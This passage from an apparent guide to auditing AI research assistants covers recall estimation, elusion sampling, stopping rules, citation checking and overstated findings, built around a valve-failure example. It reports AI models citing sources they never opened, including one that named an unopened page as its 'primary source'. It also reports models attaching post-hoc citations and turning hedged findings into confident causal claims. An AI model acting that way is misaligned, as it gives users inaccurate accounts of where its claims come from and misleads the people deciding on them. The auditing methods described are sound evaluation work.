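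Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, give a version of the formula for small samples and its margin of error. For the valves, the estimate is again 133, with a 95% interval of 123 to 144, which would put recall between 84% and 98%. The interval accounts for chance, but not for the possibility that the two runs tend to miss the same documents.

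Spoor and colleagues looked for trials in a diabetes journal in two ways, by searching the medical database Medline and by having a person go through the journal by hand. They had good reason to think the two searches were nearly independent, because the person overlooked articles through human error, while Medline missed articles with poor indexing or unclear abstracts. The method gave an estimate of 160 trials in all, including two that both searches had missed.

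Two runs of one assistant are much less independent. Suppose 30 more relevant reports are scans that neither run can read. The runs still find 100 and 80 with 60 in common, so the estimate stays at 133, but the archive now holds at least 163 relevant reports and recall is at most 74%. Similar searches can make recall look too high because the formula gives a lower total when the overlap is larger, even if the overlap is large only because the searches are alike, and two identical runs would always give an estimated recall of 100%.

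Published figures allow a test of this on real tools. In the Figalová study, two runs of GPT-5.4 with the same set-up each kept about 261 of the 316 eligible studies. Twenty-nine eligible studies were in only one of the two lists, which implies that about 246 were in both. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of about 276 eligible studies. The two runs together kept about 275, so they would appear to have found nearly all of them, but they had left out about 40 that the researchers knew to be eligible.

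The formula does even worse on the Spanish plume search. Codex and ChatGPT Deep Research, which both used GPT-5.6 Sol, found 42 and 40 articles. All five tools together found 57, so these two must have had at least 25 in common. Capture-recapture would then estimate at most 67 articles, but there were at least 102.

The error can go the other way if the searches divide the work, for example if one run concentrates on old reports and the other on new ones. Their overlap is then small and the estimated total too high. But two runs of the same assistant are more likely to miss the same documents, which makes the estimated total too low. A capture-recapture estimate that the search found 60% of the relevant documents would therefore be a good reason to search again, but an estimate of 90% is weak evidence that the search was good.

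### The elusion test

The remaining method is to examine the reports the search didn't flag. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no statistical method can substitute for this. For example, two archives could have the same 150 flagged reports, even though one has no relevant reports among its other 4,850 and the other has 500. An auditor who reads only the flagged reports can't tell which archive they came from.

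*Elusion* is the share of relevant documents among those the search set aside. The auditor draws a random sample of, say, 600 from the 4,850 unflagged reports, and two engineers judge them under the protocol. It helps to shuffle in some flagged reports, so that the engineers don't come to expect that everything is irrelevant. Suppose three of the 600 are relevant. Elusion is then 0.5%, which suggests that about 24 relevant reports remain in the 4,850, and

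$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{120}{120 + 4850 \times 3/600} \approx 83\%$$

This estimate doesn't depend on how the assistant searched or whether its two runs were alike, but it is imprecise because it rests on only three relevant reports. The 95% interval for elusion is about 0.1% to 1.45%, or 5 to 70 missed reports, so recall could be between about 63% and 96%. Each relevant report in the sample also represents eight in the archive, so estimated recall would rise to 88% if the engineers decided that one of the three didn't qualify, and drop to 79% if they accepted a borderline fourth. Both engineers should therefore read every doubtful report in the sample in full.

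The formula's count of 120 relevant reports can also be wrong. In legal work, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers have already read. If a second review found that only 100 of the 120 valve reports were relevant, recall would be about 80%. The 30 flagged reports that the engineers rejected might also include a relevant one.

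Courts have begun to ask for the details behind such tests. In a dispute reproduced on FindLaw, a US court ordered the company Deal Genius in January 2023 to test a sample of the documents its search had excluded. The company had to disclose how many documents it had excluded, how many it sampled and how many of those were relevant. An auditor should give the same numbers, because an elusion rate of 0.5% could come from 3 relevant reports in a sample of 600 or 1 in a sample of 200.

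### Why rare evidence needs large samples

A search can have a low elusion rate simply because relevant reports are rare, even if it missed many of them. The original, narrower valve question has 40 relevant reports, and the assistant read 24 of them. The other 16 are among the 4,970 reports it didn't read, so elusion is 0.3% while recall is only 60%. A random sample of 600 of the unread reports would have about a one in eight chance of containing none of the 16.

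Accuracy misleads in the same way. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test in which a small language model had sorted studies for a systematic review. The model rejected all 4,496 studies, but its accuracy was still 96% because only 172 of them were relevant. Its elusion, at 3.8%, also looks good.

Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021) say in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* that a simple random sample needs to contain about 385 relevant documents to measure recall within five percentage points at 95% confidence. If 1% of a collection is relevant, the sample needs about 38,500 documents in total. They also describe an "odd fixation" among lawyers on samples of 2,399, a size that measures elusion to within two percentage points. In the valve archive, that margin would be 97 reports, nearly as many as the two runs found.

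Even if the 600 sampled reports had included no relevant ones, the auditor could be 95% sure only that fewer than 23 remained, which means recall of at least 85%. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the necessary sample grows in proportion to the number of excluded documents divided by the number of misses the auditor wants to rule out, and that no cleverer design can do fundamentally better. To be 95% sure that fewer than five relevant valve reports remained, the engineers would have to read about 2,200 and find none relevant, and to be 95% sure that none remained, they would have to read 4,608 of the 4,850.

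Blair and Maron had this problem too. For most of their requests, less than 2% of the documents were relevant, so they sampled from parts of the collection where they expected to find more. This gave them an upper limit on recall, since they did not count relevant documents elsewhere. The valve auditor could similarly read all the scans, or all the laboratory tests on seals. This targeted search is probably the better way to find Report 4410, but its results can't be included in the elusion calculation, which assumes that every unflagged report had the same chance of selection.

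### When to stop searching

If the estimated recall is too low, the auditor can search again, but then needs a rule for when to stop. Most of the research on stopping rules comes from *technology-assisted review*, which lawyers and systematic reviewers use on large collections. Software ranks the documents, people judge those at the top, and the software uses their judgments to rerank the rest.

Some stopping rules use only the rate at which the search finds new relevant documents. The knee method, for example, stops the search when that rate becomes much lower than before. It requires no extra work, but the rate may fall only because the software has run out of documents resembling the ones it already found.

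Other rules estimate recall from a random sample. A common procedure is to update the estimate after every batch and stop the first time it reaches the target. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) shows that this procedure is biased, because estimates fluctuate and the first one to reach the target is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. In the paper's example, every document in the collection is relevant and the target is 50% recall. If the reviewers sample ten documents at random and stop when the review reaches the fifth of them, their true recall averages about 45%.

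The same bias affects an auditor who repeats the elusion test. Suppose a search passes if a sample of 600 contains no relevant report. The search that missed 16 of 40 reports has a 13% chance of passing on the first attempt. If the auditor draws a fresh sample after every failure, the search has a 49% chance of passing within five attempts, even though it has found no more reports.

The solution is to fix the stopping rule in advance. Under Cormack and Grossman's Target method, which Lewis and colleagues confirm is valid, reviewers draw random documents until they have ten relevant ones, hide these from the software, and review until all ten have turned up again. If reviewers have found less than 70% of the relevant documents, the chance that all ten are among them is below 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. In the valve archive, reviewers would have to read about 350 random reports to collect the ten.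 The method is wasteful because reviewers who need only 70% of the relevant documents will on average have found 91% by the time the tenth turns up. Lewis and colleagues extend the method to samples of any size, and find that a larger sample usually reduces the total amount of reviewing because reviewers can stop sooner.

An audit protocol should therefore state the sample size, the pass mark and how many attempts are allowed. The auditor should then report every attempt, including the failures.

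Two papers from 2026 question whether recall is the right target. In *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) stop screening documents when the evidence settles the decision, such as whether a medical test detects more than 75% of cases. After each new study, they recalculate the estimate and its 95% interval, and they stop once the whole interval lies on one side of 75%. Across 135 such questions, this led to the same decision as the full evidence 92.6% of the time. By the stopping point, reviewers had found only 41.5% of the relevant studies on average and had skipped 74% of the documents.

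That shows recall can matter very little for some decisions, but it is less clear that the new rule improves on older ones. On the same questions, one version of the knee method skipped slightly more documents (75%) and agreed with the full evidence more often (98% of the time). The new rule did better on a second measure, false alarms, where it skipped 85% of the documents and reached the same decision 97% of the time. Fletcher and Stevenson also warn that the new rule may be unreliable when there are few studies.

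Confidence-based stopping suits questions where each document adds to an average, such as how many V-type valves fail per year. It works much less well for questions about why a valve failed, because one careful trial can overturn ten reports that repeat the same guess. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) goes further and weighs the effort of reading more against its expected value for the decision. For example, ten more hours of reading may be worthwhile before the company orders 500 seals, but not before it orders two.

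### Access, and why the next run may differ

Before spending ten hours on a sample, an auditor should check whether the assistant could open the documents. Al Kalbani and colleagues ran Codex and Claude Code twice each with the same prompt, once without a login and once signed in to a university library. Codex got 42 of the 102 articles without the login and 82 with it, while Claude Code got 15 and 79. With only one run per condition, some of the change may be chance, but chance alone is unlikely to explain gains of 40 and 64 articles.

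There were other barriers besides paywalls. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, so Claude Code found none of the 11 articles there before login, while Codex found eight. Some of the older literature is online only as images, which a phrase search can't match. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar returned 183. For the valves, the equivalent check takes the auditor minutes and consists of comparing the protocol's saved file list with the files that the assistant's account can open and search.

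Even with the same access, the next run may find different documents. The librarian Aaron Tay notes that repeating an ordinary keyword search usually returns the same results if the database hasn't changed. *Auditing GenAI Literature Search Workflows* (Leon and Kudelka, 2026) tested four AI search tools over sixteen runs, recording up to 20 results per run. Plain-language prompts often returned too few records and overlapped little with a list that librarians had built. Formal queries with AND and OR made more of the records checkable, but results were still unstable across repeated runs. Screening decisions can also vary between runs. The two GPT-5.4 runs in the Figalová study had nearly equal recall but disagreed on 94 of the 1,131 records.

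A recall estimate therefore applies to one run, not to the product. The auditor has to test the run that produced the answer, using its saved list of documents, because a new run would be a different search. Drift can be useful, though, because a second run can find some of what the first missed. If the elusion test is right and the archive holds about 144 relevant reports, the first valve run found 69% of them and the two runs together found 83%.

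## Checking each claim against the passage it cites

Once the protocol is written and the search has been tested, the auditor can read the answer and compare it with its sources. The auditor splits the answer into claims, decides which ones need a citation, opens each cited report, finds the passage that bears on the claim, and judges whether it supports the claim. The choices made in these steps can change the error rate a great deal, so the protocol should settle them in advance.

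### Splitting the answer into claims

The last sentence of the valve answer is the hardest to split: "The seal hardened early because the supplier cured batch 7 at too low a temperature." Suppose Report 1182 does describe the hardening as early. Report 3067 does record a low curing temperature, but for its own batch 7, the seal rings that went into a different type of valve. An auditor could split the sentence in three ways:

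| Split | Claims | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | The whole sentence | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| At "because" | The seal hardened early; the supplier cured batch 7 at too low a temperature | 0 of 2 (0%) |
| Into everything it asserts | The same two claims; the leaking valve's seal came from that batch; the low temperature made it harden early | 2 of 4 (50%) |

Splitting the sentence at "because" misses the error, since each half matches a report and the causal claim linking them is never checked. Checking the whole sentence catches the error but doesn't show where it is.

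Very fine splitting has a drawback too, which is that easy claims dilute the errors. "One valve from batch 7 leaked at 31 bar" contains three small claims, all correct. Judged sentence by sentence, the valve answer has two errors in four claims, or 50%. Split as finely as possible, it has three errors in ten, or 30%, although not a word of it has changed. Error rates are therefore comparable only if the auditors used the same splitting rule, and it is safer to list the errors as well. (The valve protocol avoids part of the problem, because one major error fails the answer whatever the rate.)

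An auditor can split an answer wherever one part could be wrong while the rest is right, and treat every "because" as a separate claim. Each claim should also make sense by itself. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a citation attached only to the word "tallest", when the full claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world. In the valve answer, the auditor has to replace "it" with "the valve that leaked at 31 bar" and specify what "batch 7" is a batch of. "Batch 7" refers to batches of different things in the two reports, which shows that the link is invented.

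### Deciding which claims need a citation

Wallat and colleagues also give the example of a model that was asked how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The model put citations on the word "novel" and on the title, which was already in the question, but none on "three months". An auditor who only counts citations would consider this answer well sourced. It makes more sense to require a source for every factual claim that helps answer the question, and to ignore citations on restatements of the question.

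The first sentence of the valve answer has no citation, even though it answers the yes-or-no part of the question. Before marking this as a fault, the auditor should check whether a citation elsewhere in the answer covers it. Hirsch and colleagues told their annotators that a sentence's citation may appear in an earlier sentence or in a list of references at the end. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) uses a parser that applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Under that rule, the second sentence's citation of Report 1182 also covers the first sentence, and the report supports it. But the rule can be unfair when an assistant writes two sentences of its own reasoning before a cited fact, because the checker then tests the reasoning against a source that the assistant didn't offer as evidence for it.

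### Reading the passage and ruling on it

The auditor next must check that the source opened. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, fetched 7,293 web pages with a simple program that doesn't run a page's scripts. About a fifth of the pages that servers reported as successfully delivered lacked their main content. The program had received a bot check, an empty frame or the site's homepage instead.

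Pages without usable content can make good citations look bad. Zhang rechecked 6,156 pairs of claims and web sources from an older dataset. When Zhang counted every delivered page as readable, 21.9% of the sources that had supported their claim in 2023 no longer seemed to do so. Excluding pages without usable content reduced this to 5.8%. Some easily checked warning signs, mainly very short text and redirects to the homepage, caught 86% of the unusable responses and wrongly flagged about 6% of the good ones. In the valve archive, the equivalent problem is a scanned report that looks blank to a program.

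It helps to read the cited report before looking at the claim again. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for extracting clinical trial data that follows this order. Its verifier reads the cited page and works out its own answer before comparing it with the extracted value. Otherwise it might approve a number just because it appears on the page, even if it belongs to a different question. For the valve, a colleague who hasn't seen the assistant's answer could note the pressure and the cause given in Report 1182, and the auditor could compare these notes with the claims.

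Each claim then gets one of four rulings:

| Ruling | Meaning | Example from the valve answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | A careful reader would accept the claim on the strength of the passage | The valve leaked at 31 bar. Report 1182 gives that pressure |
| Partly supporting | The passage supports only part of the claim, or a weaker version of it | Hardening caused the leak. The investigator wrote "may have contributed" |
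| Silent | The passage doesn't settle the claim either way | A low curing temperature made this seal harden early. Neither report discusses it |
| Contradicting | The passage conflicts with the claim | The seal came from the badly cured batch. Those rings went into a different type of valve |

A passage rated "partly supporting" should not automatically earn half a mark, because the part of the claim it doesn't support may be the part that matters. Here, the claim overstates a cause, which the protocol counts as a major error.

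"Silent" is the easiest ruling to get wrong, because an auditor can miss a passage that is there. Ahuja and colleagues tried a version of their system that discarded every value the verifier couldn't reproduce, and 53% of the discarded values were correct. An auditor should search the whole report, including its tables and appendices, before ruling it silent. If the claim matters to the decision, a second person should search too.

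### What a "citation accuracy" figure mixes together

Published figures for citation accuracy can depend on whether the source exists, whether it is on topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the assistant used it to produce the claim. For example, Report 3067 exists, concerns the curing of seals, and is presumably where the assistant got the curing temperature, but it doesn't support the claim. If one assistant invents 40 of its 100 sources and another overstates what 40 of its 100 real sources say, both have a citation accuracy of 60%. A link checker can catch the invented sources, but someone has to read the real ones to find the overstatements.

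**Does the source exist?** *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten models and research agents gave in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links didn't open. The researchers looked these up in the Wayback Machine, which archives web pages. An archived copy showed that the page had once existed, and they classified links without one as invented. By this test, 3% to 13% of all links had probably never existed.

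Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate of invented links, at 13.3%. OpenAI's deep research agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary search models. The two agents' pooled rate was 10.7%, against 4.8% for the search models, but nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Gemini. The finding that research agents invent more links therefore comes mostly from one product. Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but their test counts a real page as invented if the archive never copied it, which pushes the rates up.

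The ten systems were from the generation of GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5. In another test, Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a link checker to use while writing. The share of confirmed broken links fell below 1% for all three, from 16% for GPT-5.1, though the checker couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links. Invented links are now largely fixable. They are even easier to catch in a closed archive, because the auditor can compare every cited report number with the saved file list.

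**Is it on the topic, and does it support the claim?** Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on research questions. For each pair of sentence and citation, they checked whether the link worked, and a model judge decided whether the page was on the topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of the results:

| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
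|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |

For all 11 closed models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% of pages were on topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations passed the factual check. Onweller and colleagues call this last measure factual accuracy, which is a little misleading. A citation fails if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't mention it or leaves the judge uncertain, so a true claim can fail because its source was poorly chosen.

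Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 worse than GPT-5.2, though Claude Sonnet improved from 52% to 59% between versions 4.5 and 4.6. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. A later study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away, though its results are not directly comparable. In answers from agents such as ChatGPT, the citation right after a claim supported it only 30% to 46% of the time. Other claims had support elsewhere, including in pages the agents had found but not cited.

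Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls (such as searches and page visits) from 2 to 150. As the limit rose, the share of citations that passed the check on facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The shares that passed the checks on links and topics stayed above 92%. They report an average fall of about 42%, but this is the mean of 62 and 22 percentage points and describes neither model well. For GPT-5.4, more than half of the fall came as the limit rose from 2 to 10 calls.

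The paper attributes the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine makes more mistakes about what each one contains. That is plausible, but the method could also account for some of the fall. The judge compares each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that correctly combines two pages can fail against both, and an agent that reads more pages may well write more such sentences. Either way, a long search is no reason to check the citations less carefully.

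### DeepTRACE's two matrices

*DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, builds two matrices with a row for each statement and a column for each source. The *citation matrix* has a 1 wherever the statement cites the source. The *factual-support matrix* has a 1 wherever the source supports the statement, whether or not the assistant cited it. Together they reveal claims that have no citation and sources that the assistant listed but never cited, which checking citations one by one would miss.

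Suppose the valve answer ends with a list of three sources. Two are Reports 1182 and 3067. The third is Report 1190, a repair note that records the same valve from batch 7 leaking at 31 bar, but which the answer never cites. With each sentence as one claim, the matrices are:

| Claim | Cites 1182 | Cites 3067 | Cites 1190 | 1182 supports | 3067 supports | 1190 supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
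| V-type valves have failed below their rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One from batch 7 leaked at 31 bar | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| It leaked because its seal had hardened | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The seal hardened because of poor curing | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer makes four citations, and only the one for the 31-bar leak has a 1 in the same position in both matrices. *Citation accuracy*, the share of citations whose source supports the claim, is therefore 1/4, or 25%. *Citation thoroughness* is the share of pairs of a claim and a supporting source that the assistant cited. It cited one of four, so this is also 25%. Two of the four claims have no support from any listed source, and one of the three sources is uncited.

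These scores depend on how the auditor treats partial support. DeepTRACE's model judge can answer "full", "partial" or "none", but each matrix entry must be 1 or 0. The example counts the investigator's "may have contributed" as 0. Counting it as 1 would double citation accuracy to 50% and raise thoroughness to 2/5, or 40%. The matrix also can't show when two sources support a claim only in combination.

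Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to nine public systems and evaluated the answers in August 2025. Citation accuracy for the deep research agents ranged from about 40% to 80%. GPT-5's deep research mode did best, at 79%, while GPT-5 with ordinary web search scored 31%. The judge's rulings on support correlated only moderately with people's rulings (0.62 on 100 test cases), so small differences between systems mean little.

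The figures for unsupported statements warrant more caution. They range from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. Perplexity's answers averaged about six citations with an accuracy of 58%, so three or four citations per answer should have supported the sentences they were attached to. But the 97.5% figure implies that almost none of the roughly seven relevant sentences per answer had any support. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations were attached to sentences that DeepTRACE classed as irrelevant, which seems unlikely.

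DeepTRACE also measures balance. An answer can argue only one side and still have a perfect score for citation accuracy. Of the 303 questions, 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels. An answer counted as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against the slant. Five of the deep research agents gave one-sided answers to between 55% and 95% of these questions, while a sixth, YouChat's ARI mode, never did. GPT-5's agent argued mostly for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly against a ban when asked why it should not. Slanted wording makes one-sided answers more likely, so the rates may be lower for neutral questions. But the engineer's question is slanted too, since asking why a valve failed assumes that it did.

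### Did the assistant use the source?

The quickest test is to check the assistant's log to see whether it opened the cited page. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a report in which the model MiniMax-M3 cited a Volkswagen web page as its "primary source" for several sustainability ratings. The log showed that the model never tried to open that page. It had tried two similar addresses a total of 25 times, and every attempt failed. The ratings must have come from search results or from the model's memory.

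A log is less useful when the assistant did open the source, because the assistant may still have written the sentence first and looked for a citation afterwards. Schreieder and colleagues found in their survey that some systems are designed to work this way. Wallat and colleagues call it *post-rationalization* when a model answers from memory and then cites a passage that seems to fit. The passage may still support the claim, but the citation doesn't show where the claim came from.

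Wallat and colleagues propose two tests. The first alters the relevant information in the cited document, after which the model should change its statement or rely on other evidence. The second adds irrelevant documents, which should not change the citations as long as the answer stays the same. They ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a model built for answering with citations. They copied a few words from the model's answer into another passage and asked the question again. The model then cited that passage in 57% of cases if it had previously identified the passage as relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases if the passage was chosen at random.

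Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After the researchers added four words of this answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the plot summary instead. The model switched citations in this way for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, but only 3% on a set based on other web pages.

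Khan and Bhuyan also subtract the result of an unedited run:

$$\text{effect of the edit} = P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{edited}) - P(\text{cites the passage} \mid \text{unedited})$$

The need for a comparison without the planted words is clearest where Khan and Bhuyan planted them in a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer in 79% to 90% of cases, compared with 100% without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that it cited. Without this comparison, the first figure would look damning. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge as a weakness that the planted passage does contain words from the claim, so a model that cites it may only be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

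To test the valve answer, the auditor could copy the archive, change "31 bar" to "34 bar" in Report 1182, and ask again. If the new answer gives 34 bar, the assistant took the figure from that report. If it still gives 31 bar and cites Report 1182, the figure came from elsewhere, perhaps from the repair note. Deleting Report 1182 is a cruder test, because an assistant that used the report the first time may take the same figure from the repair note once the report is gone. Either test needs several runs with the original archive for comparison. If the 31-bar claim is missing from nine of ten runs without the report and from four of ten runs with it, deleting the report accounts for only 50 of the 90 percentage points.

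An experiment in law shows how much the results of such a test depend on what is edited. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to decide legal questions and name the authority behind each decision. The models named the right authority in at least two thirds of cases. But when the researchers replaced it with an unrelated one, the decision changed in only 30% to 77% of cases on two sets of court decisions, and in 0% to 22% on a third. The results from the third set are the weakest evidence that the models didn't rely on the authority they named, because the researchers changed only the name of the earlier case and not the text around it. A careful lawyer might have given the same answer after that change. In the other two sets, some decisions would rightly be the same under both authorities.

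For a single decision, such as whether to replace the seals, whether the cited passage supports the claim matters more than whether the assistant used that passage. If Report 1182 shows that the valve leaked at 31 bar, the engineer can rely on that figure wherever the assistant got it. Testing whether an assistant uses the passages it cites is more valuable when a company is choosing an assistant. An assistant that attaches citations by matching words will probably make mistakes wherever the same words mean different things, as "batch 7" does here, including in answers that nobody checks.

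## Checking whether findings were overstated or changed in meaning

Suppose the engineer asks the assistant to shorten its valve answer to one sentence for the managers, and gets this:

> Hardened seals cause V-type valves to leak heavily below their rated pressure (Report 1182).

Report 1182 describes a V-type valve, a hardened seal and a leak below 40 bar, so a hurried checker may well pass the sentence. But the investigator wrote something much weaker:

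> In March 2019, one V-type valve on a hot-water line leaked about two litres an hour at 31 bar. Its seal had hardened, which I think may have contributed to the leak.

A fully supported claim can still mislead by leaving out a relevant detail. "A V-type valve leaked at 31 bar" is true, but a manager who doesn't know that the line carried hot water may order new seals for the cold lines as well.

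### A comparison sheet for source and claim

A sheet with one row for each kind of change makes the checker examine more than the main fact. It works best if the checker fills in the source column before rereading the claim.

| | Report 1182 | The assistant's sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | "may have" | No hedge | Stronger |
| Causal or correlational wording | "contributed to" | "cause" | Stronger |
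| Population and conditions | One valve, on a hot-water line | V-type valves in general | Broader |
| Size of effect | Two litres an hour, at 31 bar | "heavily", with no figures | Vaguer, probably larger |
| Date | March 2019 | Present tense, no date | Broader |
| Who asserts it | The investigator, as an opinion | Nobody; the sentence states it as fact | Lost |

Certainty and causal wording need separate rows because an assistant can correct one without correcting the other. "Hardening may have caused the leak" restores the doubt but still omits the possibility that hardening was only one of several causes. *DeepFact* (2026) includes a constructed example of this error. The original sentence says perseverance was "among the factors associated with better listening scores" for language learners. The altered sentence calls perseverance the "primary factor" and says that motivation and age had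 little influence.

Most of the rows have precedents. *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024) compared 800 pairs of findings, one from a paper and the other from a news story or tweet about it, on causality, certainty, generality and sensationalism. *CompareDR* (2026) instructs its model judge to preserve conditions, scale, dates and denominators when checking a citation. *RIGOURATE* (2026) suggests what to look for in the certainty and size rows. It found that overstatement in scientific papers was associated with words like "will" and "guaranteed", words like "fully" and "completely", and overly exact numbers.

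The source column should come from the body of the report, because a summary at the top may overstate the findings. Isch, Dörr and colleagues examined 194,631 social science articles based on cross-sectional data, which record a single moment and generally can't show causation. Yet 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, according to the study's abstract as reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences* (2026). An assistant that screens and summarises abstracts can repeat these overstatements even when its summaries are faithful to the abstracts.

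A caveat elsewhere in the answer doesn't correct a misstated claim. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested how search assistants describe earlier work on a research question and found that they often wrongly described a cited paper as a near match for the question. Depending on the system, 58% to 90% of these errors appeared in answers that also acknowledged the question was still open.

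Not every change on the sheet is an error. Preserving everything in the source column would take 29 words instead of the assistant's 12. The managers may not care that the leak happened in March, but they need to know that the investigator was unsure and that the evidence comes from one valve on a hot line. The checker should record every change but count as errors only those that could affect the decision, as the protocol already requires for major errors.

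### Findings that turn into general rules

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. They classed a conclusion as generalized if it applied to a whole category without specifying how many of its members, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one trial found that weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in youths with type 2 diabetes, some of whom were also taking metformin or insulin. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease.

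Peters and Chin-Yee found generalized conclusions in 20 of 100 medical abstracts. When they simply asked models to summarize the abstracts, the number rose to 89 in summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 65 in those by ChatGPT-4o. They report that summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. This is reassuring for Claude 2, which had 19 generalized conclusions, but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had 40, just short of a significant difference.

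In the study's best-known result, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in human ones (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). This comes from a smaller part of the study, in which GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 600 summaries of 100 medical articles. The human summaries came from NEJM Journal Watch, where experts write for other experts. The paper's abstract describes the models' summaries as "nearly five times more likely" to generalize, which overstates the effect. If 40% of the human summaries had generalized, for example, odds 4.85 times as high would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, just under twice the human rate.

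The measure also counts harmless changes. One of the paper's examples of overgeneralization is a summary that changed "was associated" to "is associated" in a finding about surgery for obesity. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader conclusions were warranted, so their rates don't show how often a reader would have been misled.

All ten models are old, but later tests have found similar problems. The website Silicon Canals describes a follow-up by Isch and colleagues in which five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each summarised 100 cross-sectional articles. When the prompt asked for plain language or real-world significance, unhedged causal claims were more common in every model's summaries than in the abstracts. Giving the models the full text instead of the abstract made no detectable difference. The engineer's request for one sentence for the managers is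 probably similar to the prompts that led to more unhedged claims.

People also overstate findings or change their meaning. *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies* found that 27.2% of statements in diabetes guidelines expressed causation differently from the studies they cited, often more strongly. In another experiment by Isch and colleagues, half the participants who read an abstract with no causal claim wrote a causal summary of it. An auditor who drafts a corrected answer should therefore check it against the sheet as well.

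### Measuring changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied certainty separately from the other kinds of change. If $c(x)$ is the certainty that a text $x$ expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the change between a source $x_o$ and a model's rewrite $x_M$ is

$$\delta = c(x_M) - c(x_o)$$

A positive $\delta$ means that the rewrite is more certain than the source. *Certainty distortion* is the share of rewrites in which $\delta$ is not zero:

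$$\text{CD} = \frac{\text{number of rewrites with } \delta \neq 0}{\text{number of rewrites}}$$

This measures how often certainty changes, not how much, so a slight shift counts the same as one from "may" to "is". Because $c$ can't be read directly off a text, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini compare each source with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and rate which was more certain on a five-point scale. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties.

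Five models paraphrased single-sentence scientific findings, rewrote them as newspaper sentences, paraphrased single sentences from radiology reports, and simplified those for patients. Averaged over the four tasks, certainty distortion ranged from 30% for GPT-5.4-nano to 49.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. Distortion was highest in newspaper rewriting, at up to 75%. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

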